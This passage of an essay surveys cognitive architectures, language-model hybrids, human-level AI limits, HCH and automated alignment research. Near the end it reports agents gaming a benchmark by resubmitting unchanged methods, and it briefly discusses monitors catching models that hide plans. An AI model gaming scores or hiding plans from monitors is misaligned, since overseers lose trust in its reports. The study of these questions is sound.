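Soar then learns from the episode through chunking. It traces back through the rules that led to the answer, finds the facts about the original situation that the answer depended on, and makes them the conditions of a new rule. The next time those conditions hold, the robot picks the red block straight away. A person can read both the new rule and the reasoning it came from. Chunking needs reasoning that always produces the same result from the same facts (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*).

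### One ACT-R retrieval

ACT-R keeps facts in declarative memory and rules in procedural memory. (It calls a stored fact a "chunk", which has nothing to do with chunking in Soar.) It can retrieve only one fact at a time and fire only one rule at a time, and each rule takes 50 milliseconds. How easily it retrieves a fact depends on the fact's activation, which rises with each use and then decays. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, give the equations for activation *A* and retrieval time *T*:

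$$A = \log \sum_i (t-t_i)^{-d} \qquad T = F e^{-A}$$

Here *t* − *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time since the *i*th use, *d* is the rate of decay and *F* is a scaling factor.

Suppose a student has used the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia twice, 100 seconds ago and 25 seconds ago. With *d* at 0.5, a common setting, the earlier use contributes 0.1 and the later one 0.2. The activation is the logarithm of 0.3, or about −1.20. If *F* is 0.3 seconds, retrieval takes 1.0 seconds. The rules that request the fact and act on it add 0.1 seconds, and the student also needs time to read the question and press a key.

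ACT-R can predict errors too, because activation varies randomly and retrieval fails if it falls below a threshold. *Exploration in Free Word Association Networks* (2013) uses this part of the theory to model which words come to mind. With a threshold τ and a noise setting *s*, the chance of recall is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\tau-A)/s}}$$

The table uses a threshold of −2 and a noise setting of 0.3.

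| Situation | Sum over uses | Activation | Retrieval time | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used 100 and 25 seconds ago | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.0 s | 93% |
| Used only once, 25 seconds ago | 0.20 | −1.61 | 1.5 s | 79% |
| Used twice, but the question comes a minute later | 0.19 | −1.67 | 1.6 s | 75% |

*Understanding ACT-R* (2013) explains that activation uses a logarithm because John Anderson, the psychologist who developed ACT-R, treats it as the log-odds that a fact will be needed. Odds of 0.3, for example, correspond to a probability of about 23%. On this view, forgetting is a sensible way to keep the most useful facts easy to retrieve.

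If an ACT-R model answers too slowly, a person can see why, because its designers wrote down what each quantity means. The last use of the fact supplied 0.2 of the total, and a person can calculate what would happen without it. No single number in a language model records when the model last used a fact, and changing one of its parameters can affect its answers on many unrelated subjects. Researchers have to run experiments to work out what a network is doing.

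The equations are legible partly because they leave out detail. They summarise how recall changes with practice and time, but don't describe how a brain stores the name Canberra. Conjecture would probably accept that omission, since it wanted to copy the logic of human thought rather than the neurons. But a legible equation can still be wrong about people, so the architectures also need evidence that they match human behaviour.

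### How well the models fit people

Some models built in cognitive architectures fit human data impressively well. In the Remote Associates Test, people see three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and have to find one that goes with all of them ("cheese"). Laird reports that a Soar model accounted for 98% of the variation in how difficult people found the problems. Another Soar program started with written descriptions of rules, turned them into faster skills through practice, and reproduced human learning curves in mental arithmetic and text editing.

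However, researchers can adjust these models in many ways. ACT-R has dozens of settings besides the ones in the example. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) uses a decay of 0.35 for working memory, which keeps an unrehearsed item available for about 18 seconds, much as in a classic memory experiment. Another version of ACT-R makes a memory decay faster if the person practised it while it was still fresh, because people remember things longer when they space out their practice. Each change may be justified, but a model adjusted to match known results needs testing on new ones.

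Stocco and colleagues also criticise how the field judges whether a model fits human data. They looked at 15 journal papers on ACT-R from the previous two years, and none used likelihood, the probability a model assigns to what people did. Most researchers report measures such as correlation. If people take 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds to answer three questions and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6 seconds, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is badly wrong.

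### The common model of cognition

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", later called the common model of cognition, based on what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture called Sigma share. The model has working memory at the centre, connected to perception, movement, declarative memory and procedural memory. It has no separate module for planning or language. Complex thought comes from long sequences of simple steps, each lasting about 50 milliseconds.

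A developer of humanlike AI could use this standard model of the mind as a starting plan, and agreement among separate research programmes might suggest that the plan is right. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord questioned whether the evidence for convergence was good enough, and thought the model had a glaring omission. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) objects to the comparison with the standard model in physics, because a model of the mind has no equivalent of the symmetry laws that make the physics model predictive, and researchers haven't agreed on a level of detail. The architectures have also borrowed from one another. Soar's memory for facts uses the activation equation from ACT-R, so their agreement on that point is not independent evidence.

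The differences between ACT-R and Soar are more useful for judging cognitive emulation. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of slots, while Soar's has no size limit. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird says that Soar's design makes complex agents easier to build but is less likely to reproduce the way people manage short-term memory. Soar also learns a rule from a single experience. To make it learn at a human pace, researchers had to change it so that it learnt each rule several times before using it.

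A system made of readable parts doesn't automatically stay within human limits. Designers have to add those limits, and anyone who mainly wants a capable agent has a reason to leave them out.

### What people built, and where it stopped

ACT-R also had a practical use in cognitive tutors, programs that teach subjects such as algebra using rules for both correct methods and common mistakes. If a student turns 3(*x* + 4) = 15 into 3*x* + 4 = 15, the tutor can match the error to a rule for multiplying only the first term and give a relevant hint. The tutor has to represent the student's reasoning to do this, so a program that only produced correct answers would be much less useful.

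The largest Soar system, TacAir-Soar, uses over 8,000 rules to fly simulated military aircraft. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour training exercise in 1997. It could carry out most of the missions such aircraft fly, coordinate with people and accept new orders in flight. This is good evidence that explicit rules can produce skilled, believable behaviour in a complicated job.

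But the job had manuals, standard commands and a simulator that supplied the positions of other aircraft as data. If a programmer wrote and tested ten rules a day, 8,000 rules would take 800 working days, and few of them would help a system review a contract. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) says that architectures lost popularity in AI because they needed many hand-written rules and worked only in areas that people could describe in formal logic.

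Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities that a humanlike agent should have, and gave it eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no". Common sense was one of the two, and Soar also has no built-in way to learn categories from what it perceives. He added that a harsher judge would mark many of the "yes" ratings down to "partial", because showing an ability in a few tasks doesn't prove that it works in general. Soar has handled millions of rules and facts without becoming too slow, so storage isn't the main problem. Laird most wants an agent that can build up its own abilities from a basic starting point. A Soar agent called Rosie learnt more than 60 games and puzzles from spoken or written instructions, but got little further without a person closely guiding it.

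This record gives cognitive emulation some support, because people can design a readable way to choose actions, deal with gaps in knowledge and learn from the result. But after 40 years, they still have no comparable way to supply the enormous amount of everyday knowledge that human reasoning uses.

### Language models inside the structure

Language models have that knowledge, so an obvious plan is to put one inside an architecture. Sumers and colleagues proposed CoALA, a framework for doing this. A CoALA agent has a working memory and separate long-term memories for experiences, facts and skills. In each cycle, it proposes possible actions, evaluates them and carries one out. The language model does much of the reasoning that hand-written rules used to do. Sumers and colleagues compare the model to an enormous set of probabilistic production rules that people can't read.

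The agent's skills are therefore partly in its code, which people can read, and partly in the model's parameters. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent rewrite its own code is much riskier than letting it store new facts, because the changes could introduce bugs or subvert the designers' intentions.

CoALA keeps the layout of the older architectures but fewer of their mechanisms. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that CoALA requires neither chunking nor a formula for activation. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) says CoALA has become the standard reference for agent memory but doesn't specify that a fact should last until better evidence replaces it and that a memory of yesterday's conversation should fade. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that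 ACT-R links what enters working memory, how long retrieval takes and which action is worth taking, while software agents often handle these separately.

Even when developers borrow a formula, they may lose what made it humanlike. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) scores memories by how often the system has used them successfully, how much time has passed since a relevant event, and how important they are. Its formula can't distinguish two uses close together from two far apart, though ACT-R can. The paper calls the formula an engineering approximation and doesn't claim that it matches human memory.

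*CogRec* (2025), a stricter hybrid that recommends products or other items, keeps Soar in control. Soar applies its own rules until it reaches an impasse, then queries a language model. Chunking stores the model's advice as a new rule, so Soar can handle similar cases without another query. More of the system becomes readable as it learns. However, when Soar resolves an impasse by itself, chunking can trace which facts mattered. A language model's answer has no such trace, so a person may be able to read the resulting rule but not find out why it is right or when it will fail.

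*NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. This could remove much of the manual work that held Soar back, and people could inspect the rules before running them. But reviewers could struggle to keep up with the new rules, as they could with Conjecture's growing libraries of routines.

Tenenbaum describes a different approach, in which a language model translates a question into a probabilistic program that states what might be true and how likely each possibility is. The program then does the reasoning, using the laws of probability. Since the model only has to understand language, it could be much smaller than today's leading models. People can read the program that does the inference, but its conclusions still depend heavily on the translation. If the model leaves out a possible cause of a patient's symptoms, the program will reason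 correctly from an incomplete list of causes. Tenenbaum says this approach is far less developed than the industry's large models.

Developers could remove the language model from a hybrid to measure how much of the system's ability is in its readable part. If CogRec still made good recommendations from its stored rules, those rules would contain much of what it needed. A CoALA agent would probably stop working altogether, in which case inspecting its memories and decision cycle would reveal little about where its intelligence was. Replacing the model with a weaker one would be a less drastic test.

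### Training on the steps themselves

Developers can also leave the reasoning to a neural network but train it on the reasoning steps as well as the actions. In *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), one part of the agent writes a thought, such as a plan to open a door to reach a box, and another part reads it and chooses an action. Training penalises both parts for departing from the demonstrations. In a simulated grid of rooms and objects, the agent learnt faster than one trained by ordinary behavioural cloning and did better on unfamiliar tasks. Hu and Clune could also prevent almost all forbidden actions by stopping the agent when it wrote that it was about to take one.

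The researchers took the thoughts from a program that solved the tasks and translated them into sentences, so the experiment didn't show that the method works with human thinking. Hu and Clune hoped to use recordings of people talking while they work, but people leave out a lot when they talk, and the network would have to fill the gaps in its own way. Even in the grid world, the readable thought gave the agent's next aim but not how the network chose or achieved it.

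In step-by-step supervision, people judge a model's reasoning instead of supplying it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained a second model to predict these judgements and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

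This training favours correct steps, whether or not a person would have thought of them. That hardly matters in mathematics, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. It matters more for judgements that are hard to check from the written steps alone, such as whether a contract's wording is unusual.

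## Whether AI held to human level would be useful enough

Every way of keeping AI within a human range gives up some ability, and what remains could be enough for some people's needs but not for others'. A company needs a product that customers will choose over its rivals'. The public wants most of the benefits people hope for from AI, such as new medicines and cheaper services, and can get many of them from human-level AI even if a stronger system is possible. People who fear a catastrophe want to end the period in which some other developer could build a dangerous system.

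### What human-level copies could do

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep The Future Human* that people should not build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He still expects "huge utility" from other systems, including general ones at human level.

One reason to think AI held to human level would be useful enough is that software can be copied, sped up and run without breaks. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a competent engineer, each ten times as fast as she is. They supply 100,000 worker-years of labour a year, or about 440,000 if they also work through her nights and weekends off. Copies can also hand over work without losing knowledge. If a human team lost 5% of its knowledge with each change of staff, it would have about 60% left after ten changes. A developer can save a copy's complete state, so the next copy can start with everything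 the last one knew.

More labour doesn't always finish a job sooner. Suppose that 100 engineers would take ten years over a project, and that two of those years are spent waiting for experiments. The other eight years contain 800 worker-years of thinking, which the copies could in principle supply in about three days. The experiments would still take two years, so the project would finish just under five times sooner. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the time has to be spent waiting and the rest goes *n* times faster, the speed-up is

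$$S = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/n} < \frac{1}{f}$$

If *f* is 0.2, the speed-up stays below 5 however many copies there are. If the thinking can't be divided among more workers at all, only the copies' tenfold speed helps, and the project goes about 3.6 times as fast.

The copies would make more difference to the number of projects, since they could do the thinking for 125 projects of this size each year if there were enough laboratories to run the experiments. A more capable system might need fewer experiments, but adding copies of the same engineer wouldn't reduce the number needed. The copies also share her blind spots, so asking 10,000 of them to check a design is much less useful than asking 10,000 different engineers.

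By the public's standard, human-level AI could be very useful. It would help most where skilled workers are scarce, as in teaching, legal advice and routine medical care, and least with problems that no person could solve even with plenty of time.

### Large populations of human-level systems

The copies are useful because they are fast and numerous, but this also puts them outside the human range, so they would fail Conjecture's test of swapping systems for people.

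Suppose that people in a particular job do something seriously harmful once every 10,000 working years on average. A company with 100 such employees would average one incident a century, while the copies would average ten a year. The incidents might also cluster, because copies facing the same temptation will tend to respond in the same way. Between annual audits, each copy would do ten years' work.

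Some institutions also depend on people being slow to coordinate. An authoritarian government can often break up a small protest before it grows, because people need time to find out who else would join. AI systems that exchanged thousands of messages a minute could organise much faster, for good or bad purposes.

Evidence that one imitator is as safe as one person doesn't show that a large population of them is safe. The population needs its own safety argument, covering how many copies run, how fast they work and what they can say to one another. Tighter limits on these make the argument easier to make but reduce the amount of useful work the population can do.

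### The cost of accepting the limit alone

A company that kept its AI at human level could still sell plenty to customers who value predictability, but there is more and more work it couldn't offer. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". He has an interest in the claim because he runs Anthropic, but there are striking examples. *AI #196* (2026), an edition of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, credits Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859.

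Even short delays put an AI company at a competitive disadvantage. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argue for limits on AI in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They say that OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that accepted a permanent limit on its AI's capabilities would fall much further behind than one that delayed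 training by six weeks.

A country that holds its AI to human level may be at less of a disadvantage than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese developers train on American models' outputs and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if those companies slowed down. The article concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or research methods would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. This argument is about slowing down, though, and if American companies stopped at a fixed level, Chinese developers could eventually pass it through their own research.

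A limit that only one developer accepts does little by itself to end the dangerous period. Conjecture hoped that bounded systems would speed up research enough to end "the acute risk period" before anyone deployed the first AI with general human-level ability. If bounded systems didn't achieve this, the limit would have to apply to all other developers too.

### Laws and agreements

*A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes a three-phase plan that would bind everyone. Countries would first pass laws that keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. Researchers would wait until then to develop a science of intelligence and build very powerful AI that people can control. A plan like this would give slow methods such as cognitive emulation the time they need, but it depends on governments keeping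 an unusually demanding agreement for decades.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation a training run can use. Members would track AI chips, check how their owners use them and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People would keep access to current AI. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that Britain first ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other states.

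In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began asking for limits. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in ability so that safety work could keep up. His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law that would require companies building the most advanced models to assess risks, undergo independent testing and give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) notes that an expert agency would set those levels and that Amodei proposed no values.

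In a post published the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI exceeds people, which developers could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Their proposal is closer to the argument for human-level AI than Amodei's plan is, but it would allow systems above human level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the post left open who would enforce the limits.

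The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, has estimated how much time some of these measures would gain. The figures for delays and waiting periods come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The last row comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes that auditors check how companies divide their computing power.

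| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous abilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model to improve AI, as Anthropic now does | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months for full automation of AI research |
| Capping the share of computing power spent on making AI more capable at 15% | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

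These are rough estimates from a model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that the figures for waiting periods are very uncertain. He also thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. Even so, the estimates suggest that the measures companies have already adopted gain very little time. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough either, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

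Some critics want much more than Amodei, who rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an international deal. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but hardly argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

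Others distrust the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects to giving officials the power to shut AI down when Amodei has no plan for keeping them honest. He also expects the largest companies, with their many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which would reduce their compliance costs but not the risk that the largest companies will shape the rules.

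### Whether an inspector could check the limit

A law that limited AI to human level would have to specify which humans to use for comparison. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, and a model that matched the best specialist in every field would know far more than any single person. People also do better when they have more time and access to books. The law would therefore need a list of abilities, with a standard and test conditions for each.

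It is much easier to show by testing that a system has an ability than to show that it lacks one. For example, someone who tested the chess model Maia-2 only at its novice setting would badly underestimate how well it can play.

Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests measuring something simpler. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants developers to compare models by how well they predict text. Perplexity is calculated from *L*, the average log loss per token:

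$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure for *L* fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Pachocki expects major new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until they can monitor AI better, but has not said what the first limit should be.

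Companies' losses per token are hard to compare. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65, and only the second appears to have crossed the limit. An inspector could fix this by testing both models on the same text, which neither had seen in training, and dividing each total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

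A harder problem is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. According to Mint's *Explained* (2026), Pachocki admits, among other weaknesses, that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An inspector who relied on it would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

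There is also no perplexity score that corresponds to human level. The lowest possible score is unknown, and it depends on how predictable the text is, not on how clever people are. Limiting how low perplexity can go could even weaken Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation, because they expect an imitator to become safer as it predicts people better. Yudkowsky's argument supports such a limit, since the last gains in prediction may require abilities that the people who wrote the text didn't have.

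Inspectors could more easily check computing power, the number of copies and speed. They could count chips, and engineers could design chips that limit how fast a model runs or that stop working when a regulator withholds a licence. Inspectors could also check training logs to see whether a developer had used RL. But better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power, and anyone who moved a model to hidden chips could run as many copies as those chips allowed.

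A law could therefore permit, for example, up to 100 copies of a model trained only by imitation, running at human speed. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of enforcing it. The law wouldn't guarantee that the model's ability stayed at human level, since an imitator can combine what thousands of people know. It would also allow only 100 worker-years a year instead of 100,000.

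## Imitating human researchers to speed up alignment work

A developer could train AI systems to imitate researchers whom people already trust, run many copies, and have them work on alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI to do what people intend. Even a limited number of human-level copies could research how to make stronger systems safe.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that if AI greatly speeds up work on making AI more capable, while safety work still depends on a few slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks this would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and could then help people build one. If developers could copy a top researcher well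 enough to trust the copy on work they can't check, they would have an alignment MVP quickly. Carlsmith considers it a "very open question" whether this is possible.

The simplest version of the plan is to run one faithful copy of Bob faster as computers improve. Conjecture hoped to use CoEms instead, so that people could read the reasoning as well as the results. It expected CoEms to speed up work on how people come to know things, and on formal alignment methods that would still apply to superintelligence. Christiano's early proposals were more ambitious, because he was trying to use imitation to get much more ability than any one person has.

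### A person who can consult copies

Suppose Bob has an hour to decide whether a monitoring program would catch a model that hides its plans. He can pass three smaller questions to copies of himself: how a model might hide a plan, which of those methods would leave traces in its logs, and how often the program has missed planted examples. Each copy also has an hour and can pass three questions of its own to further copies. Christiano called this recursive arrangement HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

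In theory the tree of questions goes on forever, but a real one has to stop somewhere. The last column of the table assumes that each hour's work has an independent 99% chance of being right.

| Levels below the first | Copies on the lowest level | Total hours of work | Chance that every piece is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (Bob himself) | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 96% |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 88% |
| 3 | 27 | 40 | 67% |
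| 4 | 81 | 121 | 30% |

With four levels below the first, Bob's answer draws on 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 hours of work. If everyone sends out their three questions at the same time, he has it within five hours, even at human speed. Ten levels below the first would give him about 88,600 hours of work, or more than 40 working years. But the chance of a mistake somewhere in the tree also grows, so HCH needs people who notice when an answer from below looks wrong.

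Imitative amplification trains a model towards HCH. Developers first train a model to copy what Bob does alone in an hour. Bob then answers new questions with that model's help, and a second model learns to copy Bob and his assistant together, so each of its answers represents four hours of work. The third model's answers represent 13 hours and the fifth's 121. Each model is trained only to imitate a person with increasingly capable assistants, and developers never reward it for results.

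This would raise the ability ceiling while keeping each piece of work close to something Bob might do in an hour. But the later models would have to do a lot in one go. The fifth has to produce what would otherwise take 121 hours, and if it does this badly, Bob will build its mistakes into the examples for the next model. A wrong but persuasive answer could also pass all the way up the tree, because nobody in it has more than an hour to check anything.

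### Whether people can split problems this way

HCH depends on factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by dividing it into pieces that make sense on their own. The non-profit Ought (2020) tested part of this idea using film reviews by Roger Ebert. Someone who had read a whole review made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. Another reader added quotations that counted against the claim. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the whole argument failed if any step did.

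Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The best settings for combining their estimates gave an accuracy of 55% with the claim alone, 65% with quotations, and 69% with smaller claims between the quotations and the main claim. That last version accepted 11 of 49 claims, ten of them correctly, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data and called the method brittle. Judges disagreed widely, and other reasonable settings lowered the accuracy to between 55% and 67%. The data didn't show whether the extra level of claims had helped.

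Some failures came from the rules of the experiment. One review called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", which made judges think the characters were in high school. The rest of the review suggested they were older, but the evidence was spread over several passages, and the other reader could reply only with short quotations. Allowing explanations would fix that. It is harder to see how to fix the cases where no single sentence stated the reviewer's opinion and it came across only from a long paragraph as a whole. Research can have the same problem. A scientist may distrust a result because of 20 small oddities, none of which would worry a colleague on its own.

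The same group's earlier experiment, in 2018, was closer to doing research than to judging it. Programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay, each for ten minutes, with only the notes and code that earlier players had left. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four, but many puzzles got only a few turns, so the low total is weak evidence about the method. The longest relay, which went through 41 people, is more informative, because a one-line bug remained at the end that nobody had had time to find. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, had a model split up arithmetic problems and found that it made more mistakes as the problems became more deeply nested.

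These tests are small and early, and an expert with an hour could do much more than a stranger with ten minutes. Still, the results give little reason to expect that 121 separate hours of work would accomplish as much as one person working for three weeks.

### Objections to copying researchers

Published papers leave out the false starts, so an imitator trained on them may learn what good research looks like without learning how to do it. Alignment is also a young field with few experts, so it has few papers to learn from.

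Developers could respond by recording researchers while they work, though the recordings would still leave out some of their thinking. If 50 researchers each recorded 1,000 hours a year of notes, code, conversation and thinking aloud, at 2,000 words an hour, they would produce 100 million words a year. That is very little for language-model training, but it could be enough to fine-tune an existing model to imitate particular people. HCH makes the task easier because it only requires imitating short stretches of work, and thousands of examples of what someone does in an hour are far easier to collect than even a few of what they do in ten years.

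Copies might also drift during long deliberation. No researcher has spent the equivalent of 50 years thinking about one problem with only copies of himself to talk to, and an imitator's small errors can lead it into situations its training never covered. HCH limits this by starting each copy afresh and stopping it after an hour, but this also means no copy gains the understanding that comes from years spent on a problem. The questions may drift too, since a copy at the fourth level answers a question that another copy wrote. Developers could check for this by giving the real Bob a random sample of questions from deep in the tree and comparing his answers with the copies' answers.

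Blind spots are harder to deal with, because adding more copies doesn't average them out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI researchers could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them meant any harm. Suppose ten papers conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is about 5%. Ten papers by copies of Bob would probably be much closer to the second case.

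Developers could reduce the problem by imitating people who disagree with each other. For example, copies of Bob's critics could review the work of Bob's copies. The imitators would probably still share a base model and its mistakes, but human researchers share assumptions too. Imitation also avoids another problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe. When training rewards work that human reviewers like, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. A pure imitator isn't trained to win approval. If it is accurate, it makes Bob's mistakes about as often as he does, and his colleagues have practice finding them.

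The last objection is that alignment work is hard to grade. Carlsmith points out that some research improves a number that anyone can check, and some makes predictions that an experiment can test. For other work, such as deciding whether a safety argument has missed a danger, people can only think about it and argue. In most sciences, people discover mistakes when later work fails, but they might discover a mistake about whether a superintelligence is safe only after it has caused a catastrophe.

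Imitation avoids this problem during training, which needs only a record of what Bob did, not a grade. But developers would still need to find out whether the copy was as good as Bob on the questions they couldn't grade. They would also have to decide that Bob was worth copying, and experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

Carlsmith would start with experimental alignment research, which people can check fairly well, and use the results to improve ways of checking other alignment research. Developers could test an imitator on increasingly difficult problems to see whether it keeps matching the person it imitates, until the problems become too hard for them to judge. If it matched throughout, that would be good evidence that it would also match on slightly harder problems, unless it was deliberately misleading them.

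### What automated researchers have done

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 alignment work that is easy to grade. They chose ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, each with several public tests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip, and the agents could read one another's results.

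For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven faults the researchers covered, the agents beat the researchers' best idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which makes it look better than it is. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help.

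The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating. Two of the three researchers work at or with Anthropic, but they openly acknowledge that the results cover only faults people already know how to measure, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive a lot of further RL.

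In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the direction.

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one of them about controlling the personas that language models adopt. Opus had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

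The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped the ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats or made smaller claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of the other project, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults.

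Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, the faults were basic enough that a more neutral grader would probably have rejected the papers too.

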